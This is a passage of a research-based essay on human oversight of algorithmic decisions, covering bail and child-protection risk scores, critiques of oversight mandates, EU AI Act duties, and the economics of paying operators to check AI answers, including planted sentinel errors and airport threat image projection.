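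Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before a law introduced recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, judges released 32% of them without money bail. Afterwards, the rate rose by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

Mentioning the risk level became compulsory at the same time, so part of the change may have come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges already used the levels by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same. Being on the low side made lenient bail 7.9 percentage points more likely before the law and 9.9 points more likely after it. The ratio of these effects implies that judges already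 used the levels in about 80% of cases. After correcting for the other cases, Albright concludes that the recommendation itself made lenient bail 30–40% more common for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk, an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 points from a base of 16%.

A simpler check is to look at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges have little need for a checklist to see that these people are low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

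Albright explains the change with a model of the judge's own costs. A judge who requires money may end up jailing someone who can't pay, which happens with probability P_d and costs the judge c_d. A judge who doesn't require money may be blamed if the defendant misbehaves, which happens with probability P_m and costs c_m. The judge therefore requires money when

P_m × c_m > P_d × c_d

Suppose half of the defendants who must pay stay in jail, c_d is 1 and c_m is 5. The judge requires money whenever the risk of misconduct is above 0.5/5 = 10%. If the legislature's recommendation halves the blame, c_m falls to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 0.5/2.5 = 20%, even though the judge has learned nothing new about the defendant. Following advice therefore reduces the judge's loss from a mistake, whereas in the model of McLaughlin and Spiess, deviating from advice increases the loss.

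McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that the legislature may now take some of the blame for a lenient choice. Anecdotal evidence from New York supports this, as some judges there stressed in court that the law had forced them to release people. But the Kentucky data can't show whether judges felt protected from blame or thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Judges also had to give a reason for overriding the recommendation, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. In the current abstract, Albright claims more broadly that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions", which fits all of these explanations.

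The legislature, not the algorithm, made the policy decision of where to set the cut-off. The law recommended leniency for every score below 14 out of 24, and Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched judges' existing behavior. Recommendations can also encourage harshness. Albright cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the algorithm stopped recommending release, although its predictions changed at the same time.

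More lenient bail also didn't greatly reduce the number of people in jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia, found little effect on incarceration in either state and large differences among judges. Some defendants who no longer had to pay bail would presumably have found the money and been released anyway.

### Which judges override well

Bail is a good setting for studying mistakes because the law gives judges a narrow goal. They should release most defendants while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests, and they may not use detention as a punishment. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares 62 judges with an algorithm in 37,855 cases from a large city on the US east coast. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

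A judge may override the algorithm often because they prefer to release more people, or fewer, than it recommends. To control for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them miss court or are rearrested, a misconduct rate of 20%. If 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rates safest would have done the same, its misconduct rate is 15%. Because both groups contain 80 people, the judge's higher rate comes from which defendants the judge released rather than how many.

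The judge jailed some of the 80 people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows what they would have done if freed. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, Angelova and colleagues could use the results of judges who released nearly everyone below a given score to estimate how the whole group would have behaved. For scores where no judge did so, they extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%.

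On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, which is further evidence that the number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality.

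The better judges seem to have used private information well. In a survey, they gave more weight than the others to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race and were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The weaker judges also reacted strongly to unrelated cases. After hearing one in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants. Angelova and colleagues treat this as poor filtering of noise, but Albright notes that it could also be a response to blame, because a recent violent crime makes the next lenient decision riskier for the judge. Comparing judges at equal release rates only partly distinguishes these explanations. Becoming equally cautious about everyone would lower a judge's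 release rate without making the judge look less skilled, but caution applied mainly to defendants resembling the violent offender would make the judge look less skilled, whatever the motive.

The method also needs a single agreed goal. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes, so the gap probably isn't explained by judges caring about different types of misconduct. But they caution that the method doesn't suit sentencing, where a judge may legitimately weigh punishment and youth as well as risk. For example, it would count a Virginia judge as unskilled for being lenient with a high-risk teenager because of their age.

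*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) uses as a case study a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw a risk score. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score based on nine risk factors, for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 1,891 cases and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

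Imai and colleagues looked for mistakes by estimating effects separately for people who would offend only if released and people who would not offend either way. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to, so the estimates depend on statistical assumptions. But they allow researchers to distinguish an unnecessarily harsh decision from one that prevents a crime, which researchers can't do by comparing average detention rates.

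In a later analysis of the same trial, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following it automatically would have made them less accurate. These findings seem to contradict those of Angelova and colleagues, but the two studies used different algorithms. Grimon and Mills (2025) also point out in *Better Together?* that the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge. Judges vary so much that this one could easily belong to the skilled minority.

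### Child protection workers who used the score without following it

Grimon and Mills ran a much larger trial in a Colorado county, with hundreds of social workers. Agencies there receive many reports of possible abuse or neglect and can't visit every family. Each weekday morning, teams of about five workers discussed the new reports and agreed to investigate about 30% of the families.

The county added a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's earlier contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. Workers could already look up almost all of this history, so the score mostly saved them the effort of piecing it together. Teams could see the scores only for randomly chosen households. They did not have to consult the score and faced no professional penalty for ignoring it,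 but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months. Teams with the score carried out no more investigations than teams without it, and they weren't more likely to investigate high-scoring children. In both groups, the chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score. Measuring success by agreement with the algorithm would have suggested that the workers were ignoring it.

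In hospital records, however, children whose scores were available had 21% fewer later admissions for injuries, a fall of about 0.03 per child from an average of 0.17 (p = 0.068). An index combining six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% on that index fell by 60%, although Grimon and Mills hadn't planned that comparison in advance. The teams investigated more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health.

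Their discussion notes suggest that, with the family's history summarized in one number, workers paid more attention to what the number left out, such as changes in the household and the details of the new allegation. The benefits were greatest in complicated cases. Workers also had to judge how much another visit would help, but the score predicted only how much danger a child was in. A high score was therefore a poor reason for a visit if the agency already knew the family well, and the agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year.

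This is good evidence that many departures from the score reflected useful private information, because laziness or stubbornness wouldn't have reduced injuries. It doesn't show that every departure was wise. Some of the main results are only borderline significant, and the study detected no change in later reports to the agency or in removals from home. Grimon and Mills couldn't legally let the algorithm decide alone, but they estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone.

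The score may also have changed how workers treated Black children. When teams did not have the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than other children with similar scores. The rates were about the same when teams had it. Only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

Two features of the county's process may have made incentives less of a problem. The score reduced the work of reading a family's history, so using it took less effort than ignoring it. Workers also decided in a group, usually with a supervisor opening the score in front of everyone, which makes it harder to skip a case unnoticed. The trial didn't vary either feature, so this is a guess.

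In a second trial, officials followed the score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records. Foster placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Fewer reports are a less direct sign of safety than fewer injuries, partly because a child in foster care may have less contact with the people who prompted the original report. But together the trials show that officials without performance pay can use a score well, even when they don't follow it closely.

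### Does requiring a human make a flawed system acceptable?

Governments often answer objections to an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the best-known critique of that promise, examines 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, stress officials' discretion or demand meaningful human involvement. Green argues that these policies assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests people can't reliably detect an algorithm's errors or correct its biases.

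He concludes from this that a rule requiring human oversight makes a faulty tool look safe, so an agency can adopt the tool without fixing it. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error. In Tschiatschek and colleagues' terms, the rule protects the strategic decision-maker by making the practical one responsible.

Green would move the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before adopting one. The public would then review and approve the agency's case through a democratic process.

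Some critics of this view dispute the evidence. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child protection agency in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The Colorado trial also shows that human discretion can add value. These cases show that oversight can work, but they don't justify assuming that it will. Colorado tested its tool with a randomized trial, the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

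In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price object that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. An official can also explain a decision, treat the person affected with dignity or take responsibility for the result. On this view, a judge who detects no more errors than the algorithm may still be worth having. This raises another version of Green's worry, because an agency can always claim afterwards that its official was there for some purpose other than the one that failed. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to specify the human's role and design the system around it.

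Johann Laux accepts much of the pessimism but would redesign oversight instead of relying mainly on approval in advance. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he notes that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He proposes borrowing from democratic institutions, which assume that people in power are fallible. For example, overseers would have to justify their decisions, and would serve for limited periods or decide collectively.

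Green's critique is strongest where an agency has no evidence about what its officials do with a score. But advance approval has its own incentive problem, because the agency that wants the tool also gathers the evidence for it. Officials who know they are in a trial may also check more carefully than they will three years later. Virginia's judges changed their use of the score over time, so a single test before adoption would not have been enough.

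### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools that help judges apply the law to a case and systems that assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits. The Act divides responsibility for oversight between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work.

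Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with safeguards that match its risks and degree of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

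Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor how the system performs, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments made that year, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists by purpose, such as courts and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

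Both articles focus on what operators can do and what they know, and neither mentions what operators stand to gain or lose. A deployer could train its caseworkers, give them formal authority to override the system, and then mark them down in their annual reviews for using that authority. One could argue that a caseworker in that position lacks real authority, or that a reviewer with 15 seconds per file lacks the necessary support. The Act doesn't define "authority" or "support" in terms of targets, workload or discipline, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures.

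The reference to automation bias has a similar gap, because awareness of the bias may help an operator who trusts the software too much but not one who has sensibly concluded that checking isn't worth the effort. Awareness also wouldn't have mattered much in Kentucky, where judges mostly knew the risk levels already and changed their decisions when the legislature recommended leniency.

Article 27 requires public bodies, among others, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe how people will oversee it. It does not require them to include the targets their staff must meet, the time allowed for each case, or what happens to an official whose override turns out badly, but a regulator could ask for this information.

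## Can paying operators for accuracy keep them checking?

An employer who wants operators to check an AI's answers could pay them more when the final answer is right. But a good AI gets most answers right whether or not anybody checks, so most of that money rewards the AI's accuracy rather than the operator's care. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, analysed this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. As the AI becomes more reliable, it costs more to pay someone to keep checking it. The cost can rise until the employer is better off without the checks, even when the checks would be well worth the operator's effort.

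### The price of a correct answer

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, by Yin, Su and Li, extends this analysis, and a simple case of their model shows the mechanism. An operator who puts in effort e, from 0 to 1, catches an AI mistake with probability e. Effort reduces the operator's payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit of care is harder than the last. With an AI error rate of p and a reward R for each correct answer, the operator's expected payoff is

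R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

Extra effort raises the operator's expected pay at the rate Rp and the cost of effort at the rate e, so the operator works up to the point where e = Rp. To hold effort at 0.8, where the operator catches four errors in five, the employer must set R = 0.8/p. The table's last two columns show how much a missed error must cost for checking to be worth the operator's effort, and for it to be worth what the employer has to pay.

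| AI error rate | Reward per correct answer | Average pay per task | Worth the effort if a missed error costs more than | Worth the price if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 7.84 | 4 | 98 |
| 1% | 80 | 79.84 | 40 | 9,980 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 799.84 | 400 | 999,800 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, the operator catches 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 errors per task and spends effort worth 0.8²/2 = 0.32. Checking is worth the effort if a missed error costs more than 0.32/0.0008 = 400. But getting the operator to check costs the employer about 800 per task, which is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about 800/0.0008 = 1 million. If a missed error costs between 400 and 1 million, checking is worth the effort, but the employer does better without it.

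Asking operators for less effort doesn't help. Halving the effort halves the reward required, but it also halves the number of errors caught, so the price threshold stays near a million.

Nearly all the money pays for answers that would have been right without checking. An operator who never opens a file receives 799.20 per task on average, and one who checks receives 799.84, so the employer spends about 800 per task to give operators an extra 0.64 for checking.

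Operators need a smaller reward to keep checking when checks are easier. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends anything that lets people inspect the AI's work faster or more easily. If a better screen layout halved the effort of checking, the reward needed at a 0.1% error rate would fall from 800 to 400. But an AI that made a tenth as many errors would raise the reward needed tenfold, and few screen layouts can offset that increase.

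### Why fines would solve the problem

The paradox depends on the assumption that pay can't be negative, which economists call limited liability. Suppose the employer could pay 0.48 for each correct answer and charge the operator 799.52 for each wrong one. A correct answer would still earn the operator 800 more than a wrong one, so the operator would still choose an effort of 0.8. Average pay would be only 0.32 per task, just enough to cover the effort. The employer could design a similar rule for any error rate at the same average cost.

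Almost nobody would take that job, because one missed error would cancel the earnings from nearly 1,700 correct answers, and even a careful operator misses one error in five. Anyone who dislikes risk would want much more than 0.32 to accept it.

The threat of dismissal can act as a fine, but only if the job pays well enough to be worth keeping. A security guard made this point in a comment on Bruce Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006), a post about baggage screening. The guard thought people earning ten dollars an hour had little to lose by missing something, but at thirty dollars they would stay attentive for fear of losing the job. The employer would have to pay the higher wage for every hour to make a rare punishment hurt, which brings back much of the original expense.

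The model also assumes that operators know the AI's error rate, care only about pay and effort, and never change a right answer to a wrong one. Operators who take pride in their work or overestimate the AI's error rate would need a smaller reward to keep checking. Neither factor changes the direction of the result, because any motive that depends on finding errors weakens as errors become rarer.

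### Do cleverer pay rules escape it?

Yin and colleagues proved that if pay is proportional to the number of correct answers and the operator is risk-neutral (interested only in average pay), keeping effort above a given level requires average pay of at least a constant times 1/p. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case of this. Spot checks don't help, because an employer that checks one answer in ten has to pay ten times as much for each correct answer it checks.

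The second result covers any pay rule that depends only on which answers were correct and never pays less for more correct answers, such as a bonus for reaching 99% accuracy. If the operator is risk-neutral, average pay under such a rule must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p).

The proof starts from the fact that the closer the accuracy of the final answers, x, is to 1, the less an operator can raise it by trying harder. To keep the operator working, pay must therefore rise with accuracy at a rate of at least C/(1 − x), where C is a constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. Integrating that rate up to x gives a total proportional to log(1/(1 − x)), which has no upper limit as x approaches 1.

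This second obstacle is much smaller than the first. With the effort function used above and a target of 0.8, the minimum payment is 0.16 × ln(1/p), or about 0.37, 0.74 and 1.1 at error rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. An actual rule may have to pay more, but 1.1 is far below 800. The required payment grows without limit in both cases as the error rate falls, but under the second result the minimum rises by only 0.37 for each tenfold drop.

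The proof also requires one pay rule to keep the operator working at every possible error rate. An employer who knows the current error rate and can design the rule for it doesn't have to meet that requirement. Suppose the AI errs in 0.1% of cases and the employer pays a single bonus of 977 for each batch of 1,000 tasks with no mistakes. An operator who puts in an effort of 0.8 on every task finishes 82% of batches without a mistake, and by the same calculation as before, 0.8 is the best effort level for the operator. Average pay is about 0.80 per task, a thousandth of what the reward per answer would cost.

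The batch bonus has serious drawbacks. Someone has to check whether all 1,000 answers were right, and an employer who could do that cheaply would have little need for the operator. Bad luck also costs a careful operator the whole bonus almost one time in five. If the AI's error rate dropped to 0.01% and nobody adjusted the bonus rule, the operator's optimal effort would fall from 0.8 to about 0.09. Incentive collapse is therefore a severe problem under the ordinary practice of paying for each correct answer, but a weaker one for employers who can verify long runs of work and track their AI's accuracy.

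### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues instead propose paying operators only for catching errors, and making sure there are enough errors to catch. In a small, randomly chosen share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, the employer shows the operator an AI answer that it knows to be wrong. The operator can't tell which tasks these are, and earns a bonus for each one they answer correctly.

Let ρ be the share of sentinel tasks and b the bonus. The operator chooses effort e before knowing whether a task is a sentinel, so the expected payoff is ρbe − e²/2, which is highest when e = ρb. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, a bonus of 16 gives an effort of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The operator then catches 80% of the sentinels, so average pay is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 per task.

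The AI's error rate p doesn't appear in this calculation, so the cost is the same for an excellent AI as for a poor one. It equals the 0.64 difference between the careful operator and the idle one under the reward of 800. If making the sentinels costs nothing, then at an error rate of 0.1%, checking is now worth paying for once a missed error costs about 840, compared with a million before.

Companies that employ people to label data already mix in "gold" questions with known answers, but these don't have the same effect as sentinels, which work because the AI's answer to them is wrong. If the AI answers 99.9% of the gold questions correctly, an operator who copies it does too.

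The employer can use fewer sentinels if it raises the bonus. If the operator is risk-neutral, a sentinel rate of 0.5% with a bonus of 160 produces the same effort for the same average pay. But pay then depends more on luck, and an operator who dislikes risk will want higher average pay to accept that.

Operators who learn to recognize sentinels can save their effort for them. How hard they check a task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel. If they spot enough of the planted errors to put that chance at 4% for each remaining task, their effort on those tasks falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If they can identify every sentinel at a glance, they stop checking real work.

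The safest errors to plant are the AI's own past mistakes, which people have since corrected, because nothing about them looks artificial. These may run short as the AI improves, and an older version's mistakes may look dated. The employer can also alter a correct answer. If the change is too small, a careful operator may reasonably accept the answer, and if it is too large, anyone will notice it. Yin and colleagues point out that it does no harm if a planted error is easy to correct, provided that finding it takes as much reading as finding a real one. That suits proofreading, where most of the work is reading.

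Planted errors can also get into live work. If an insurer plants a wrong denial of care as a test, it needs a reliable way to stop the denial from reaching the patient when the reviewer misses it. Using closed cases avoids this danger, but it works only where the operator sees the whole case on a screen. A NaviHealth case manager who telephoned the nursing home about an old case would learn that the patient had left months ago, and could realize that the case was a test.

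Using sentinels also rewards operators for being suspicious. In the model, operators never change a correct answer, so more effort can only help. In practice, an operator who knows that some outputs are deliberately false may start rejecting correct ones, and the bonus doesn't discourage this.

Yin and colleagues estimated the savings using data from a survey of US voters after the 2020 election and data on protein structure. The task was to label data for estimating an average or a ratio with a given precision. Combining sentinels with a better choice of which items to label reduced the necessary budget by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the proteins. However, the operators were simulated and responded to the bonus as the model predicts. In one check they responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected, and the method still did better than the alternatives. The method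 therefore tolerates some errors in the employer's assumptions, but these simulations can't show whether real operators would read more carefully.

### Fake bombs in airport X-rays

Airports have planted false cases in live work for decades. Threat image projection adds a pre-recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately tells them whether the item was fake. If it was, they look at the bag again without it. The machine records how many fake items each screener finds.

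This differs from Yin and colleagues' scheme in two ways. Conventional X-ray machines show an image without recommending a decision, so screeners search for threats rather than check an AI's answer. Screeners also seldom earn a bonus for each catch. EU rules require extra training for those who score below a minimum, and Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that some airports also reward or penalize staff according to their scores.

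Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fake items also found more of the real ones. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. For a screener with the average detection rate of 79%, that would mean an increase to about 85%.

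The fake items were easier to find than the real ones, so the scores made screeners look better than they were. The scores also rose over the four years, to around 90%. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognize the images, because the airport used libraries of about 1,000 images and replaced as little as 10% of them a year. An employer that reuses an AI's old mistakes as sentinels could have the same problem.

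Telling individual screeners apart takes many fake images. Buser and colleagues recommend that airports use a score for decisions about an individual only if at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. That required 159 fake images per screener in the first half-year and 324 in the last, when most scores were high and close together. In that last half-year, 82% of the screeners had seen fewer than 324. If a claims reviewer also needed 324 and 5% of files were sentinels, reaching that number would take 6,480 files, or about a year's work at 30 files a day. An employer needs this precision to retrain or dismiss someone based on the score, but not to pay a bonus for each catch.

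Airport screeners can sometimes tell that an image is fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They thought 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. About a third of the images had at least one of these problems. The problems were much more common when the system projected the item onto loose things in a tray (65%) than into a bag (8%).

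The flaws made less difference to detection than those figures suggest. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 other screeners on the same images. Items that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find, and screeners would have missed them 6.5 percentage points more often without that flaw. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. Because the odd angles affected only about one image in six, removing them would have raised the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. The test doesn't show whether screeners at work look for signs of fakery instead of weapons, which is the more serious worry.

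None of these studies shows that the fake images make screeners more careful, because none compared screeners who see them with screeners who don't, or airports that reward the score with airports that ignore it. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to incentives, because the images also make threats appear more often, which could help even screeners who were already doing their best. This may not matter to an employer, since the images are useful if they help for either reason.

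Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports no fake item. Covert tests with real objects help prevent this.

Airports are a fairly safe place to plant errors because a fake gun that a screener misses can't end up on an aircraft, but the tests can still go wrong. AviationPros' *glitch caused atlanta airport shutdown* reports that in April 2006 a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive and pressed the button that should have identified it as a test, but the software failed to respond. Officials closed the checkpoints for two hours, which affected at least 120 flights. Schneier argued that the screeners had done everything right and that the system was badly designed, because a fault in one X-ray machine could close the whole airport. An organization that plants false outputs needs a second way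 to identify them that still works when the first one fails.

### Employers who choose not to pay

The calculations so far assume that the employer wants the checking done as cheaply as possible, but it may decide to go without checking. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists three responses that Bastani and Cachon consider rational even when a person and an AI together would produce the best results. A firm may delay or limit its use of advanced AI, use the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

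An employer can sometimes save money by choosing a less accurate AI, because operators need a larger reward per correct answer to keep checking an AI that rarely errs. Suppose a missed error costs the employer 2,000. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, a reward of 10 per correct answer is enough for full effort, so the employer pays 10 per task and no errors get through. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, full effort would require a reward of 100. The employer does better to leave this AI unchecked and lose 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 per task, which is still twice what it spends with the worse AI. With an error rate of 0.1%, the unchecked loss is only 2 per task, so the most accurate AI is the least expensive option. The employer therefore has a reason to choose a weaker system only when the better AI's error rate is in a middle range, low enough to make checking expensive but high enough that unchecked errors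 still cost more than using the weaker system.

A firm can also redesign the job so that it no longer requires care. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model a worker who can do careful work, which always succeeds, or passable work, which succeeds with probability q. The firm sees only whether the work succeeded, and pay can't be negative. To make careful work worthwhile, the firm must pay at least the difference in effort between the two, divided by 1 − q, for each success. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes both kinds of work easier but helps more with passable work. This increases the difference in effort, and so the pay that careful work requires.

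Suppose success is worth 100 to the firm, passable work succeeds 80% of the time, and the worker could get a payoff of 2 elsewhere.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of careful work | 10 | 9 |
| Effort of passable work | 6 | 3 |
| Pay needed for careful work | 4/0.2 = 20 | 6/0.2 = 30 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | 80 | 70 |
| Pay needed for passable work | 8 | 5 |
| Firm's profit from passable work | 72 | 75 |

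AI makes every task easier but leaves both the firm and the worker worse off. With AI, the firm settles for passable work instead of paying for careful work, and it makes 75 instead of 80. The worker's payoff falls from 10 to 2.

The firm might prefer that nobody used the AI, but it may be unable to prevent this. If it kept paying 20 for a success, a worker who secretly used AI and did passable work would get 0.8 × 20 − 3 = 13, compared with 10 for careful work without AI. Fahn and colleagues show that workers who can adopt AI on their own will do so even when this eventually harms both them and the firm. In a version of the model that covers a whole labour market, firms also advertise fewer vacancies when good jobs become less profitable. Workers then have worse alternatives, which makes low-effort, low-wage jobs even more attractive to firms.

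These results are theoretical and depend on AI helping more with adequate work than with excellent work. Fahn and colleagues cite studies of writing and customer support in which AI helped weaker workers most. Those findings fit the assumption, but the studies did not measure the effort of careful checking. In the model, the firm can observe only success or failure. A firm that used sentinels would have another way to recognize careful work, and less reason to give up on it.

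Sentinels lower the cost of checking, but each employer still weighs that cost against its own losses. Suppose a wrongly denied claim costs a patient 10,000 but costs the insurer only 500, because few patients appeal. If the AI errs in 0.1% of cases, checking is worth the effort to society once an error costs 400, but paying for it with sentinels is worthwhile for an employer only once an error costs that employer about 840. The insurer loses less than that per error, so it would still save money by leaving the denials unchecked.

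## What have experiments with pay shown?

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested whether pay changes how people use advice, at first with advice from simple formulas rather than AI. In some early experiments, people who earned more for correct answers made worse use of a good formula.

### Paying people to abandon a good rule

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, showed participants the grades of 20 students and asked them to predict which students had won honours. They also gave participants a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, told them its accuracy and warned them that it would be hard to beat. Those who earned nothing for accuracy generally used the formula and were right 66% of the time. Those who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and were right 63% of the time.

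Extra thought can easily lower accuracy in a task like this. Overriding the formula gains a correct answer if the formula was wrong and loses one if it was right. If someone overrides a share k of the predictions, and a share h of those overrides are right, their accuracy is 0.70 + k(2h − 1). Overriding therefore helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. Someone who overrides at random is right only 30% of the time. At that rate, overriding two of the 20 predictions gives an accuracy of 66%, and overriding three or four gives about 63%. The paid participants earned about $1.26, slightly less than the $1.40 or so they would have earned by following the formula throughout.

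Ashton (1990), in *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings*, found a similar pattern when people predicted companies' bond ratings from three financial measures. For participants without a formula, prizes for the best predictors raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58. Having to justify the ratings in writing, with no prize, raised it to 5.31. But incentives made participants who had a formula perform worse.

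The usual explanation is that pay makes people work harder, and that when they have a good formula, they put the extra work into trying to beat it. In *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, a review of 74 studies, Camerer and Hogarth (1999) make the more general point that pay can increase effort, but effort improves performance only if people have the knowledge or skill the task requires. They cite an experiment by Libby and Lipe in which participants studied a list of accounting controls. Paid participants worked about three minutes longer and recalled more of the items (12.0 compared with 9.8), but were hardly better at recognizing them on a new list (16.3 compared with 15.8).

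In Camerer and Hogarth's count, incentives improved performance in all three studies of clerical work. In studies where people made predictions from several clues, incentives helped in two and hurt in four. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) is one of the studies with mixed results. Pay improved participants' predictions when the scoring was lenient, but when the scoring penalized inaccurate predictions heavily, paid participants experimented more and did worse overall.

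The explanation that paid participants tried harder has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. It is an interpretation of the results, because Arkes and colleagues did not measure effort directly. Camerer and Hogarth warned that many of the studies in which pay hurt performance were likely to be controversial, and suggested that researchers start by trying to replicate them.

### Pricing apartments in Vienna

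A much larger experiment found the opposite effect on reliance. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026) asked 1,489 people to estimate the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Participants saw a photo, a description, review scores and a map, and gave a first estimate. About two thirds then saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Some participants received fixed pay, some performance pay based on their own accuracy, and some competed in a tournament.

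The table shows how performance pay changed behaviour compared with fixed pay. The weight-of-advice figures (0 if people ignored the algorithm's estimate, 1 if they adopted it) cover only participants who received ordinary algorithmic advice. The other figures cover all participants, including those who received no advice.

| Effect of performance pay | First apartment | Apartments 2–5 | Apartments 6–10 |
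|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| Seconds spent per apartment | +15.4 | +5.2 | +3.0 |
| Error in the final price | −1.7 (not significant) | −2.1 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |

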